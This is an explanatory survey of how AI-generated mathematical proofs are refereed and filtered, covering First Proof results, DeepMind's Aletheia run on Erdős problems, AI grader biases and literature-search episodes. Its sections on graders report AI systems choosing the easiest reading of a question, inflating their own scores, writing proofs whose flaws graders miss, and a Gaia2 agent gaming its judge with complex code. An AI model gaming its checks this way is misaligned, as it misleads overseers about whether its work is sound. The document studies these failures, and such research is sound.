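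### Deciding whether a gap can be repaired

Referees chose among four verdicts: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions and reject. The first two counted as a pass, which is what "basically correct" meant. The organisers told referees to imagine that a mathematician who knew the field had fixed any real error or gap in a solution. If they would trust the fix without checking it, the solution needed only minor revisions. Otherwise it needed major ones. A solution with no clearly salvageable strategy was a reject.

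The boundary was sometimes hard to place. ProofCouncil's approach to Problem 10 was correct, but a referee estimated that an expert would need between two days and a week to repair the write-up, and the verdict was major revisions. On Problem 8, the referees argued over whether to reject ProofCouncil's solution. They thought its unsupported "fact" was probably true, and they spent a long time looking for a proof and came up with some ideas. The editors, who turned the referees' reports into a single verdict, rejected the solution.

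Referees could not grade a correct and comprehensible solution below "minor revisions", however poor its writing or citations. Three systems passed Problem 2 under this rule by adapting Schwartz's published argument. ProofCouncil followed it line by line in places, even using the same labels, and never cited it. A journal would probably have rejected the paper for that. Missing citations also make a proof harder to check. In Problem 9, ProofCouncil called some results from recent papers "standard", so a referee had to work out where to find them.

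The table counts the editors' verdicts on the 39 solutions. ProofCouncil produced nothing for Problem 6 because of errors in OpenAI's service, though the organisers thought it would probably have passed.

| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Reject | Passed | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 | $4,799 |
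| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 | $1,014 |

Seven of the ten problems were solved by at least one system. Scientific American credited ChatGPT with four or five because some answers were borderline. The Princeton team reported that technical faults had corrupted its run, so its score probably understates what the harness can do. Nearly half the solutions were rejected, after two or three specialists had spent time on each. A few of these were openly marked as incomplete, which was almost never the case for the olympiad models' solutions in 2025.

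The scoring in a third round, in October 2026, gave systems a reason to withhold bad proofs. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) describes a correctness scale from −1 to 1, on which 0.5 or more counts as correct and a missing answer scores zero. Anthropic's entry, Siege, declined five of the ten problems and solved three of the others. A harness called MerLean solved four. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil solved nine and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, whose run cost $36, solved seven. A system built on Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, solved none.

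First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) describes how thirty experts again met for two days, this time at Carnegie Mellon University. They scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, so the scores now distinguish a correct proof with bad citations from a proof with a small gap. Only four of Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations.

### Nine mathematicians for one proof

OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture received far more attention before its release than a journal would have given it. The company had reason to be careful. Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that seven months earlier an OpenAI vice-president had announced solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems, then deleted the post when they turned out to be old results. Bloom had called that post "a dramatic misrepresentation". In May, he and eight other mathematicians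 released a companion paper alongside the company's announcement.

The nine mathematicians confirmed that the proof was correct, assessed its importance and rewrote it in a shorter form. The rewriting was itself a stringent check, because shortening a proof requires mathematicians to work out what each step is for and which steps they can drop. Other people can then check the new version independently. Quanta Magazine quotes one of the nine, Jacob Tsimerman, calling the construction "intimidating". Timothy Gowers wrote that if a human had written such a paper and the *Annals of Mathematics* had asked him for a quick opinion, "I would have recommended acceptance without any hesitation." A quick opinion is about a paper's importance, so his comment is high praise for the theorem but adds little to the evidence that the proof is correct.

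Checking this result mainly required experts' time. Nine leading researchers worked on it, whereas a journal usually uses a single referee, and some of the nine also had to produce a new write-up. They had good reasons to take part, because the conjecture was famous and its disproof came as a surprise. Few results give specialists such strong reasons. If nine experts had read each of OpenAI's 722 October manuscripts, that would have required about 6,500 readings, many of them by the same small groups of people.

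The arrangement was already under strain by August. On the 1st, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced ten results, one of which was a stronger form of Henry Yuen's 2016 theorem on quantum games. Yuen was the obvious referee, but recalls in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (Yuen, 2026) receiving the write-up a couple of days before the release and being too busy to look at it. Yuen presumed that the proof was correct because it had a Lean version. The manuscript went through the standard set-up at length and then introduced its crucial idea in Section 4 without comment, which normally makes Yuen suspicious of a paper. Yuen thought that checking the calculations might take an afternoon but would not explain why anyone would have tried this approach.

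### A reversed condition that was not there

Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki, who were organising a public review of all ten results, later raised a mistaken objection to the same proof. They audited the proof in August and reported that a condition in one of its lemmas was the wrong way round, but withdrew the objection in a revision dated 25 August.

The theorem concerns a game in which a verifier sends one question each to two players, Alice and Bob, and decides from their answers whether they win. The players cannot communicate, but they may share entangled quantum particles. Suppose their best strategy wins with a probability below 1. According to the theorem, if they play n copies of the game at once, their chance of winning every copy falls exponentially as n grows. This is not obvious because they can coordinate their answers across the copies.

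The proof assumes that some strategy wins all n copies with too high a probability ϑ, and derives a contradiction. The disputed lemma picks out a small set D of copies such that if the players win every copy in D, they will probably win a typical copy outside it. It builds D one copy at a time.

1. Start with D empty.
2. Assume that the players have won every copy in D, and work out their average chance of losing each remaining copy.
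3. If this average is above a threshold δ, at least one copy has a losing chance above δ. Add that copy to D and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

Each addition to D multiplies the chance of winning all of D by less than 1 − δ. But this chance can never fall below ϑ, because winning all n copies includes winning those in D, so the procedure must stop. For example, if ϑ is 1/1000 and δ is 0.1, D can contain at most 65 copies, however large n is. *The Exact Communication Threshold for Parallel Repetition* (2026) uses the same argument to prove a closely related lemma in a few lines.

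In OpenAI's manuscript, a bar over a symbol marks the event of losing a copy. Software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar, so the auditors read step 3 as a condition on the chance of winning. With that condition the lemma is false, because a strategy that always won would keep satisfying it, and D would grow until it included every copy. Sienicki and Sienicki found the mistake when they looked at the typeset page. The lemma needed no repair, and their revised audit lists no confirmed error in the argument.

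The result had a Lean proof. OpenAI says that its model formalised all ten arguments, and the Sienickis found no gaps listed for the main results in the published code. This made a fatal flaw in the theorem unlikely but did not settle the objection, because a manuscript can misstate a lemma that is correct in the Lean version. Other mathematicians had read the lemma correctly. *Parallel Repetition for Entangled Games with Gap Exponent Three* (2026), posted on 12 August, states it the right way round and uses it without reproving it. It also strengthens the theorem. If the best strategy for a single game wins with probability 1 − ε, OpenAI's bound on the rate of decay depends on ε¹³, and the new bound depends on ε³.

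For referees of the other results, steps they could not check were a bigger problem than errors. The Sienickis drew on 18 reports in their review and found no surviving confirmed error in any main result. They distinguish a confirmed error from a gap in the proof, an omission that a reader could fill in, and a step that the reviewer didn't check deeply enough. The proof of Ehrhart's volume conjecture falls into the last category. One reviewer asked for minor revisions, and another asked for major ones because several analytic steps were too compressed to verify. Three of the ten results had only one report each. The Sienickis organised the review and wrote part of it, so their summary is not an independent assessment of its quality.

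### Papers with no human reader

Volunteers came forward to check OpenAI's ten results, but the AI papers of 100 to 200 pages that Bloom described remain unread. Bloom attributes this to how people produce them. Authors who lack the mathematical training to verify a proof keep asking the AI to check it, and the paper "grows and grows".

A lack of training does not always lead to this outcome. Liam Price, who left university before finishing a degree, also has chatbots check one another's proofs. He gives each solution to a fresh chatbot and repeats this until the argument seems to work. But he admits he cannot verify the final version, so he looks for mathematicians who can, with Kevin Barreto's help. Their solution of Erdős problem 1196, about sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another, became a joint paper with Terence Tao, Jared Duker Lichtman and others in May 2026.

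A 200-page paper would be hard to referee even after a willing expert was found. Referees normally send questions back to the author, but an author who cannot follow the proof cannot answer them. The referee then has to find and repair every gap alone, or give up on the paper.

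## Filtering many candidate solutions before experts read them

Specialists can read only a fraction of what AI systems write, so anyone who collects hundreds of candidate proofs has to discard most of them before specialists read them. The model first looks for faults in its own answers. An AI grader, a language model asked to judge written proofs, then checks what is left. Mathematicians from other fields skim the proofs that pass, and specialists read the few that remain.

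In December 2025, Google DeepMind gave an AI system the 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's website then listed as open, and filtered its candidate solutions in this way. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) gives the counts and, on Terence Tao's advice, reports the failures as prominently as the successes.

### From 700 problems to 13 answers

The system, called Aletheia, combines the model's own checking with an AI grader. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts, which all call the same Gemini model. A Generator writes a solution, a Verifier looks for faults, and a Reviser rewrites the solution. The cycle repeats until the Verifier approves a solution or the system runs out of attempts. Liam Price does much the same by hand with fresh chatbots.

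The separate Verifier helps because a model can notice flaws in a finished answer that it missed while writing it. The DeepMind team suggests that training may encourage the model to bluff, or that a long chain of reasoning towards a wrong answer may make that answer look well supported. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports the same problem. A model asked to write a proof and assess it in one go tended to call the proof correct even when a separate grader easily found the flaws.

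Aletheia worked through the 700 problems between 2 and 9 December and returned 212 answers as potentially correct. A team of mathematicians, most of them not experts in the relevant fields, then checked these quickly, accepting that some of their judgments would be wrong. By about 21 December they had 27 candidates left for specialists, who consulted outside experts when a proof was correct but might not be new.

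In the final count, 12 of the 212 answers were too ambiguous to classify, for example because the question was open-ended. Of the other 200, 137 were fundamentally flawed and 63 were technically correct, but only 13 of those 63 answered the question Erdős had intended. Nine of the 13 were already in the literature.

"Technically correct" allowed for small repairs. In its answer to problem 652, Aletheia cited a theorem that the team could not find and used the wrong exponents from a similar one. The argument still worked with the right exponents, so the answer counted as correct.

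The table shows how many answers remained at each stage and how many a reader would have to go through to find one of the 13.

| Stage | Answers left | Share that answer the intended question | Answers per good one |
|---|---|---|---|
| All problems | 700 | 1.9% | 54 |
| After Aletheia's Verifier | 212 | 6.1% (6.5% of the 200 classified) | 16 |
| After the quick human pass | 27 | 48% | 2 |
| After the specialists | 13 | 100% | 1 |

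An answer that passed the Verifier therefore had a 31.5% chance of being mathematically correct and a 6.5% chance of being useful. Even if all 12 ambiguous answers had been useful, the chance of a useful answer would have been below 12%.

The share in the first row is a minimum, because the team had no time to read the other 488 outputs, some of which may have been correct. If none were, the Verifier raised the share of good answers 3.3-fold. The quick human pass then raised it about eightfold. That pass must also have removed at least 36 of the 63 technically correct answers, presumably because the readers saw that those answers solved a trivial version of the problem.

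*From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, warns against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proofs. The 13 include existing solutions that Aletheia found rather than produced, and nobody had established that all 700 problems were open.

Aletheia's approval was far more reliable on easier problems. It returned answers to 29 of 30 olympiad-style problems, and human graders gave those answers a score of 98.3%. It answered fewer than 60% of a set of PhD-level exercises, and more than 82% of those answers were correct. Those tests used a newer base model, and the questions had known answers.

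But a pass from the same grader would be weaker evidence that a proof is correct on open problems, because most attempts at them are wrong. Suppose a grader passes 95% of correct proofs and 20% of wrong ones. If 500 of 1,000 proofs are correct, it passes 475 correct proofs and 100 wrong ones, so a proof that passes has an 83% chance of being correct. If only 20 of the 1,000 are correct, it passes 19 correct proofs and 196 wrong ones, so a proof that passes has only a 9% chance of being correct.

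Aletheia did better on the ten problems of First Proof's first round in February 2026. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that a majority of assessors accepted its solutions to six. That would be every answer it gave, since it has no released solution for four of the problems according to *RMA* (2026), which compares AI systems on them. First Proof's organisers had written the problems recently and knew exactly what they meant, whereas the Erdős problems often came from brief remarks in old papers.

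### Correct answers to the wrong question

Fifty of the 63 technically correct answers solved a problem Erdős had not meant to ask. Most of these misreadings came from notation and definitions. Bloom's site lists its conventions, but nobody had given them to Aletheia. One term it could misread was "convolution", which combines two sequences by adding up products of their terms. To get the nth term of the result, additive convolution uses pairs of terms whose positions add up to n, while Dirichlet convolution uses pairs whose positions multiply to n. Both definitions are standard, and a problem that is hard under one may be trivial under the other.

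When a question was ambiguous, Aletheia tended to choose the reading that was easiest to answer, even if an expert would have known at once that it was not the intended one. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* compares this to reward hacking. A Verifier built on the same model and given the same text may well accept the same reading, and so pass a proof that has no gaps but answers the wrong question.

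In other cases the written question was wrong because Bloom's site or Erdős had left something out. The team's main example is Problem 75, which concerns graphs, or sets of points with lines joining some of them. A graph's chromatic number is the fewest colours needed to give every two joined points different colours. Erdős asked for a graph with chromatic number ℵ₁, the smallest uncountable infinity, in which any large finite set of points contains many points with no lines between them. A stronger version of the question requires these unjoined points to make up at least some fixed fraction of the set.

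Aletheia's answer to the stronger version starts from a very large ordered set. Each point of the graph is a pair (x, y) with x before y, and a line joins (x, y) to (y, z). To find unjoined points among any n pairs, we toss a coin for every element and keep the pairs whose first element landed heads and whose second landed tails. No line can join two of the kept pairs, because the coin for their shared element would have to land both heads and tails. Each pair has a one in four chance of being kept, so the tosses keep n/4 pairs on average, and some outcome must keep at least that many.

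The argument is correct, but the construction needs an ordered set with more than ℵ₁ elements to force the number of colours up to ℵ₁. The graph then has more than ℵ₁ points, but the question should have required exactly ℵ₁. Bloom's site had accurately copied the wording from a 1995 paper in which Erdős misstated the problem. The team discovered this only after consulting outside experts. They also had to repair an invalid step in Aletheia's proof by assuming the continuum hypothesis, an extra axiom about the sizes of infinite sets.

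### Five readers and one "standard" step

Experts can also disagree about whether a proof is complete. In Problem 1051, whole numbers a₁ < a₂ < … grow at least roughly as fast as c^(2ⁿ) for some c above 1, and the question is whether the sum 1/(a₁a₂) + 1/(a₂a₃) + … must be irrational. Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's first proof that the sum is irrational; four accepted it and one marked it incorrect.

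Five experts disagreed about an important deduction that Aletheia had justified with the words "standard comparison theorems for linear recurrences imply". Four thought the argument was standard enough to leave out, and the fifth thought the deduction was not rigorous. They still disagreed after debating it, so Feng and colleagues published a proof from another run instead.

The published proof assumes, for contradiction, that the sum is a fraction with denominator q. Let Pₙ be the product of the first n terms. The part of the sum from its nth term onwards, multiplied by qPₙ, is a positive whole number, so that part is at least 1/(qPₙ). But the terms grow so fast that it must eventually be smaller than this. To show that, the proof limits the growth of Pₙ by showing that Pₙ₊₁ is at most a constant times Pₙ², then derives the consequences line by line instead of citing a standard theorem.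 Kevin Barreto has since formalised the solution in Lean, so the theorem is true. The five mathematicians had been arguing only about how much of the proof the first version contained.

Such disagreement is common. For *IMProofBench* (2025), a test of research-level proofs, several people independently marked answers to 18 questions on a scale from 0 to 3. Their marks were identical in 56.2% of 144 comparisons and within one point of each other in 89.6%. They agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the logic was faulty.

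Some of this agreement is luck, since two people who marked at random would sometimes coincide. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The *IMProofBench* markers had a kappa of 0.40. Specialists in exactly the right subject would probably agree more often, but an AI grader that sometimes disagrees with one expert isn't necessarily worse than a second expert.

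Teams also need a rule for when experts disagree. For the first round of First Proof, *RMA* counts a solution as correct only if all its assigned experts accept it, as incorrect only if all reject it, and as inconclusive otherwise. Under that rule, Aletheia's first proof for problem 1051 would be inconclusive.

### Inflated scores

The AI graders of early 2025 were much less reliable than human markers. After marking the USAMO scripts by hand, Petrov and colleagues asked three models to grade the same scripts, giving them the marking scheme, a correct solution and a sample marking. The table compares the graders' average scores, out of 42, for six of the eleven models that wrote the scripts.

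| Model that wrote the scripts | Human judges | o3-mini as grader | o4-mini as grader | Claude 3.7 as grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 18.4 | 12.0 | 15.2 |
| o3 | 9.1 | 20.4 | 13.2 | 21.8 |
| Claude 3.7 | 1.5 | 19.0 | 2.0 | 18.4 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 23.8 | 7.1 | 18.8 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 19.3 | 12.8 | 21.0 |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 19.5 | 11.1 | 17.1 |

o3-mini inflated its own score the most, giving its scripts 19.5 points, about 22 times the 0.9 that the human judges gave. It also failed to rank the scripts correctly, which even a uniformly generous grader would have to do to be useful as a filter. It gave its highest score to QwQ, whose scripts were nearly worthless, and scored the best model's scripts below its own. Petrov and colleagues suspect that QwQ did well because it often wrote simple solutions that were easy to interpret. o3-mini gave its lowest scores to Flash-Thinking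 and Grok 3, whose scripts were chaotic.

o4-mini's grades were closer to the human ones, but it favoured scripts by models from OpenAI, its own developer. Petrov and colleagues report that it gave these scripts 41.3% more points. According to their appendix, this figure comes from a statistical test that shuffles the labels "OpenAI" and "not OpenAI", so it is not the raw gap. In the published totals, o4-mini exceeded the human score by an average of about 8.5 points for the four OpenAI models and 2.8 points for the other seven. This raw gap of 5.7 points is about 60% of the average score o4-mini gave, so 41.3% does not exaggerate the bias.

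The human judges noticed that OpenAI's models wrote unusually clear solutions. A grader that rewards clarity would favour those solutions even if it couldn't identify which model wrote them, so o4-mini's preference for them doesn't show that it recognised their source. Either way, a well-presented wrong proof is more likely to pass the filter.

### How well newer graders agree with experts

Later in 2025, Google DeepMind built a more accurate grader by giving Gemini 2.5 Pro the problem, a reference solution, marking guidelines and the answer to be marked (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, 2025). The researchers compared its scores with those of human experts for 14 public models on 60 olympiad-style problems. The correlation (a perfect correlation would be 1) was 0.96 on the easier half of the problems and 0.93 on the harder half. For 170 of DeepMind's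 internal systems, it was 0.87.

These figures suggest that the grader can rank models well, but they don't show how often it grades a single proof correctly, because errors on individual proofs can cancel out in a model's average. A grader that was too generous by five points on every proof could also still have a correlation of 1. Luong and colleagues relied on human experts for all their main results and recommend the grader only as a supplement to human checking.

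IMO-GradingBench tests graders on single proofs. It contains 1,000 solutions marked by human experts and divided into four classes of about equal size, from correct to incorrect. The balance matters because a grader can look accurate on an unbalanced set without reading the proofs. In the sample used by *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), only about 30% of solutions deserved a pass, so a program that failed every one would agree with the human markers 71.5% of the time but have a kappa of zero.

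*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (October 2026) tested 20 newer frontier models on USAMO proofs into which people had inserted errors that should lose particular marks. None of the models reached expert-level agreement. The best method was new and improved on an earlier grader's weighted kappa by 26.4%. Weighted kappa is a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more heavily.

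Olympiad graders also tend to have a correct solution to compare with each answer, which an open problem lacks. DeepMind's grader and the cheap ones in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging* both had one. Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek trained their grader to work without one. They collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs, and asked experts to score a sample of the proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (sound with minor errors) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). They then rewarded the grader according to how close its score s′ came to the expert's score s, using the formula 1 − |s′ − s|.

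Under this reward, a grader that gave 0.5 to a proof deserving 0.5 earned full reward even if the faults it described did not exist. DeepSeek therefore trained another model to check whether the grader's criticisms were real and justified the score, and multiplied the reward by that model's rating. The average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but the same model supplied the reward and measured the quality, so these figures may overstate the improvement. The grader's scores did not become more accurate, although its reports presumably became more useful to a person trying to find the error.

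### When the grader becomes the reward

DeepSeek next used the grader to train the model that writes proofs. A grader used this way gradually becomes less useful as a check, even if it does not change. Suppose a model writes 100 proofs, 50 correct and 50 wrong, and the grader catches 40 of the wrong ones. Training discourages whatever led to those 40 and reinforces whatever led to the 60 that passed, including the ten wrong ones. If this continues until the model writes only proofs like those 60, the grader will pass everything, so the share of wrong proofs it catches will have fallen from four in five to none. The outcome is worse on hard problems, because an undetected error may be much easier to produce than a correct proof.

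DeepSeek's reward encourages the writer to assess its own proofs honestly, provided that the grader detects their flaws. The writer must score its own proof, and 76% of the reward comes from the grader's score for the proof and 24% from the accuracy of the self-assessment. When the grader correctly scores a proof as worthless, the writer can receive 0.24 if it gave the same score, but receives nothing if it rated the proof perfect. If the grader misses the flaw, the writer can receive the full reward of 1 by rating the bad proof perfect. Shao and colleagues observed that as the writer improved, it produced proofs whose faults the grader might miss in a single reading.

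A grader's verdict may also depend on presentation as much as on mathematics. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) reports that a model became a better grader after training on right-or-wrong verdicts. The paper suggests that the model mainly learned to notice stylistic faults, such as missing justifications, and to estimate how often proofs are wrong. A model trained to write proofs for such a grader could raise its score by adding a justification for every step, even if some were unsound.

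The same pressure can arise without any training, whenever a system keeps revising a proof until a grader accepts it. Aletheia works this way, and its Verifier had approved all 137 of its fundamentally flawed answers. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) calls this effect in-context reward hacking and proposes testing for it by checking whether the AI grader's scores move away from human graders' scores. The paper's own system passed this test, as experts who marked two full runs without knowing the source gave scores close to the AI grader's.

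DeepMind's lower correlation on its internal systems, 0.87 against 0.93, could be a sign of this divergence. It could also be because the internal systems may have been more alike than the 14 public models, and correlations fall when the things compared are similar. The clearest case of a model exploiting its grader comes from outside mathematics. In training experiments for *Gaia2* (2026), an agent learned to pass an AI judge by filling its answers with increasingly complex code, until the researchers added another check.

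### Better graders, repeated checks and human audits

Developers can keep retraining the grader as the writer improves. DeepSeek did this with the writer's newest proofs, and for the last two rounds it replaced human marking with votes among many AI analyses. In spot checks, the resulting labels agreed well with experts. *ProofVerifier* (2026) takes its training proofs from many problem sources, models and ways of writing, because official solutions supply plenty of correct proofs but no realistic wrong ones. Like DeepSeek, *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) has a second model judge the grader's criticisms. These methods make errors harder to hide, but the writer can still learn to exploit whatever the new grader misses.

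Checking the same proof many times is surprisingly good at catching flaws that a single check would miss by chance. If each check has a 10% chance of noticing a certain flaw, the chance that 64 independent checks all miss it is 0.9⁶⁴, or about 0.1%. DeepSeek used 64 checks per proof on its hardest problems. Mathematical experts then judged that it had completely solved 20 of the 24 problems in three contests, including five of the six from the 2025 IMO. All 20 proofs had passed every check.

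The calculation fails if the checks tend to miss the same errors. All 64 came from the model that had written the proofs, and if that model cannot detect an error, asking it again will not help. Using different models is safer, and *Cost-Effective Automated Judging* takes a majority vote of three cheap ones, chosen partly because one tends to be too generous and another too strict.

Only people can show how often the whole filter fails, but they can do so by reading a sample. If experts read 30 randomly chosen proofs that the grader has passed and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in ten of the accepted proofs is wrong. To get below one in a hundred, they would need about 300 proofs without an error. The sample has to come from the current version of the model that writes the proofs, because an audit from before its latest training gives little evidence about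 what it has learned since. From a second sample, taken from the rejected answers, experts could estimate how many good proofs the filter throws away. Nobody knows that number for DeepMind's 488 rejected answers.

Auditing an AI grader takes a lot of expert time. For *QEDBENCH* (2026), which tests AI graders on university-level proofs, 48 experts spent more than 1,000 hours marking. Where possible, two experts marked each problem, and a third settled disagreements. An audit still takes far less time than having specialists read everything, and without one a developer has only the grader's scores as evidence of the proofs' quality.

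Some projects avoid AI graders. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 open Erdős problems and counts one as solved only if the AI system proves or disproves it in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%). Feng and colleagues had considered Lean for their 700 problems, but so little research mathematics exists in Lean that Aletheia would have had few known theorems to build on. Lean also would not have caught the misread questions or shortened the specialists' longest job, working out what Erdős had meant and whether someone had already answered him.

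## Finding out whether a result is already known

Language models were useful for finding existing proofs before they could prove much themselves. The best-known early case led to the post about ten Erdős problems that an OpenAI vice-president deleted in October 2025.

### The posts of October 2025

The episode began with problem 339 on Bloom's website. It concerns a set A of whole numbers such that every large enough number is a sum of at most r members of A. The question is whether the sums of exactly r different members must make up at least some fixed fraction of all whole numbers. Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, thought the problem looked too approachable to still be open. Howlett reports that Sawhney used to check such cases with Google, but this time he gave the problem to ChatGPT, which returned a reference to a solution.

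eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* dates the first post to 12 October. In it Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI called GPT-5 Pro "superhuman at literature search" and wrote that it had "solved" problem 339 "by realizing it had been solved 20 years ago". Bubeck put "solved" in quotation marks, and the meaning was clear.

Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave from a university post to work at OpenAI, then ran the same kind of search on every problem the site listed as open. Sellke announced solutions to ten problems "listed as open" and significant partial progress on eleven others. His announcement was accurate too, but readers needed to know what "open" means on Bloom's site to understand it correctly.

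Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, turned Bubeck's careful post into the claim that "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and added that they had "all been open for decades". Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, a column dated Wednesday 22 October, places Weil's post "over the weekend", which would be 18 or 19 October. About a week therefore seems to have passed between the two posts, although accounts that give only 12 October make it look as if everything happened on one day.

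Bloom replied that GPT-5 had only found papers he hadn't known about, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the episode "embarrassing". Weil's post disappeared, and Bubeck, who had also used the ambiguous phrase "found solutions", deleted a post the next day and said that people had misunderstood it. Marcus, a persistent critic of AI companies' claims, doesn't believe this explanation. According to The Decoder, the OpenAI researchers admitted their mistake.

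Olson's column errs in the other direction, saying that the model had "regurgitated" answers from the internet "as its own". GPT-5 had given Sawhney a reference to someone else's work, and Weil's post, not the model, presented the solutions as new.

### What GPT-5 contributed

Sawhney and Sellke describe the search in a chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). For each open problem, they gave GPT-5 a link or a screenshot and told it to look online for a solution or partial progress, whatever the site said about the problem's status. They ran many queries in parallel and used GPT-5 again to filter the answers. The references were generally accurate and easy to check by hand. They saw no case in which GPT-5 falsely claimed to have found a correct reference, although it sometimes overstated partial progress. In the end, they counted ten solutions and ten partial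 results. Problem 1041, the eleventh item in Sellke's post, appears separately as a corrected misprint.

Problem 339 comes from a 100-page paper by Erdős and Ronald Graham, and the search saved people from going through its roughly 700 citations by hand. Meanwhile, people were discussing the problem on Bloom's forum as if it were unsolved. Sawhney had made the same mistake as a graduate student, when he spent time on problem 490 and recommended it to other students before finding that a 1976 paper had settled it. The paper's title, "On a problem of P. Erdős", does not identify the problem.

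Sellke worked for OpenAI and Sawhney later joined it, but this hardly weakens their account because anyone can read the papers GPT-5 found. Howlett reports that by February 2026 AI tools had helped move about 100 problems into the site's "solved" column, mostly through similar literature searches.

### Why solved problems stay listed as open

Sometimes the solution uses different terms from the problem. Problem 515 concerns a function f that is smooth on the whole complex plane and is not a polynomial. It asks whether there must be a path to infinity along which the integral of |f|^(−λ) is finite for every λ above zero. A 1984 paper answers this without mentioning Erdős or the problem. It studies integrals of e^(−F), where F is a subharmonic function, meaning that its value at the centre of a circle is never more than its average around the circle. Taking F to be λ log |f| gives the integral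 in Problem 515.

That match needed careful checking because log |f| drops to minus infinity wherever f is zero, so the 1984 theorem applies only if its definition of "subharmonic" allows this. GPT-5 pointed Sawhney and Sellke to the passages that showed that it does. GPT-5 later found a 256-page survey that mentions the connection on page 27.

An answer can also be hidden in a passing remark. Problem 1043 is to determine whether, for every polynomial f with leading coefficient 1, the region where |f(z)| ≤ 1 has a projection of length at most 2 onto some straight line. Christian Pommerenke settled this in 1961, in a brief comment between two theorems, by describing a region of this kind whose projections are all longer than 2.386. Even the published review of the paper omits the comment, and most of the work behind it was in an earlier paper in German, which GPT-5 translated.

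In other cases, the answer follows from a paper's result in one easy step. For problem 750, Erdős wanted a certain kind of graph in which any m points include at least (½ − ε)m points with no lines between them. A 1982 paper instead finds (1 − ε)m points that split into two groups with no lines inside either. The larger group has at least half of these, or (½ − ε/2)m points, which is more than Erdős needed. GPT-5 supplied this step during its search without being asked.

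A problem may even have been solved before it was posed. *Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets* (2025) gives a counterexample to the conjecture in problem 707, which concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two pairs have the same difference. Its authors then found that Marshall Hall had published a different counterexample three decades before Erdős posed the problem.

### Solutions announced as new

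Barreto's Christmas claim about problem 333 failed because the answer follows from a 1977 paper by Erdős and D. J. Newman, published before Erdős asked the question. The paper's main theorem is about finite sets, while the problem is about infinite ones. Erdős and Newman call the step between them a familiar process and don't spell it out, so a search for the problem's wording would probably have missed the paper. The Google DeepMind team could correct Barreto within hours because Aletheia had found the paper earlier that month. Quanta Magazine reports that Barreto, who had now made this mistake twice, asked the site's members to put more effort into literature searches.

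Problem 397 turned out to be an old competition question. Let Cₘ be the number of ways to choose m things from 2m. The problem asks whether there are only finitely many equations between products of different Cₘ, and Aletheia found an infinite family of them. The smallest is

C₃ × C₄ × C₅₀ = C₂ × C₆ × C₄₉.

The counterexample works because C₂ × C₆ (5,544) is 3.96 times C₃ × C₄ (1,400), and C₅₀ is also exactly 3.96 times C₄₉. GPT-5.2 Pro, working with Harmonic's proof system Aristotle, later produced the same counterexample independently. Someone then noticed that the question was essentially a problem from the 2012 selection test for China's IMO team, which a commenter on an olympiad forum had called "too easy".

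After an AI system produced a proof for problem 281, posed in 1980, the first searches found no earlier solution. A user of Bloom's site called KoishiChan then noticed that a little-known theorem by Rogers immediately reduces the problem to a result that Harold Davenport and Erdős proved in 1936. Rogers's theorem doesn't seem to be available online, which would explain why AI searches missed it. Erdős was apparently unaware of the theorem as well. The AI system's proof is still new because it uses a different argument.

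The original 1975 statement of Problem 1026 was also vague. *The story of Erdős problem #1026* calls it "rather ambiguous" and credits the solution to a mix of existing literature, online collaboration and AI tools. Feng and colleagues list the problem with 281, 333 and 397 as AI-assisted results that people announced as new before finding that the literature already covered them.

By 4 January 2026, Barreto and Liam Price had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier solution. The problem asks how large the gap a + b − n can be when a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. For example, if a = 7, b = 5 and n = 10, the gap is 2, and 7! × 5! divides 10! × 2!. Erdős's wording allowed trivial solutions. If b = n, the two products are identical and the gap equals a, which can be as large as you like. The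 AI solution keeps a and b well below n and shows that the gap can still grow in proportion to log n.

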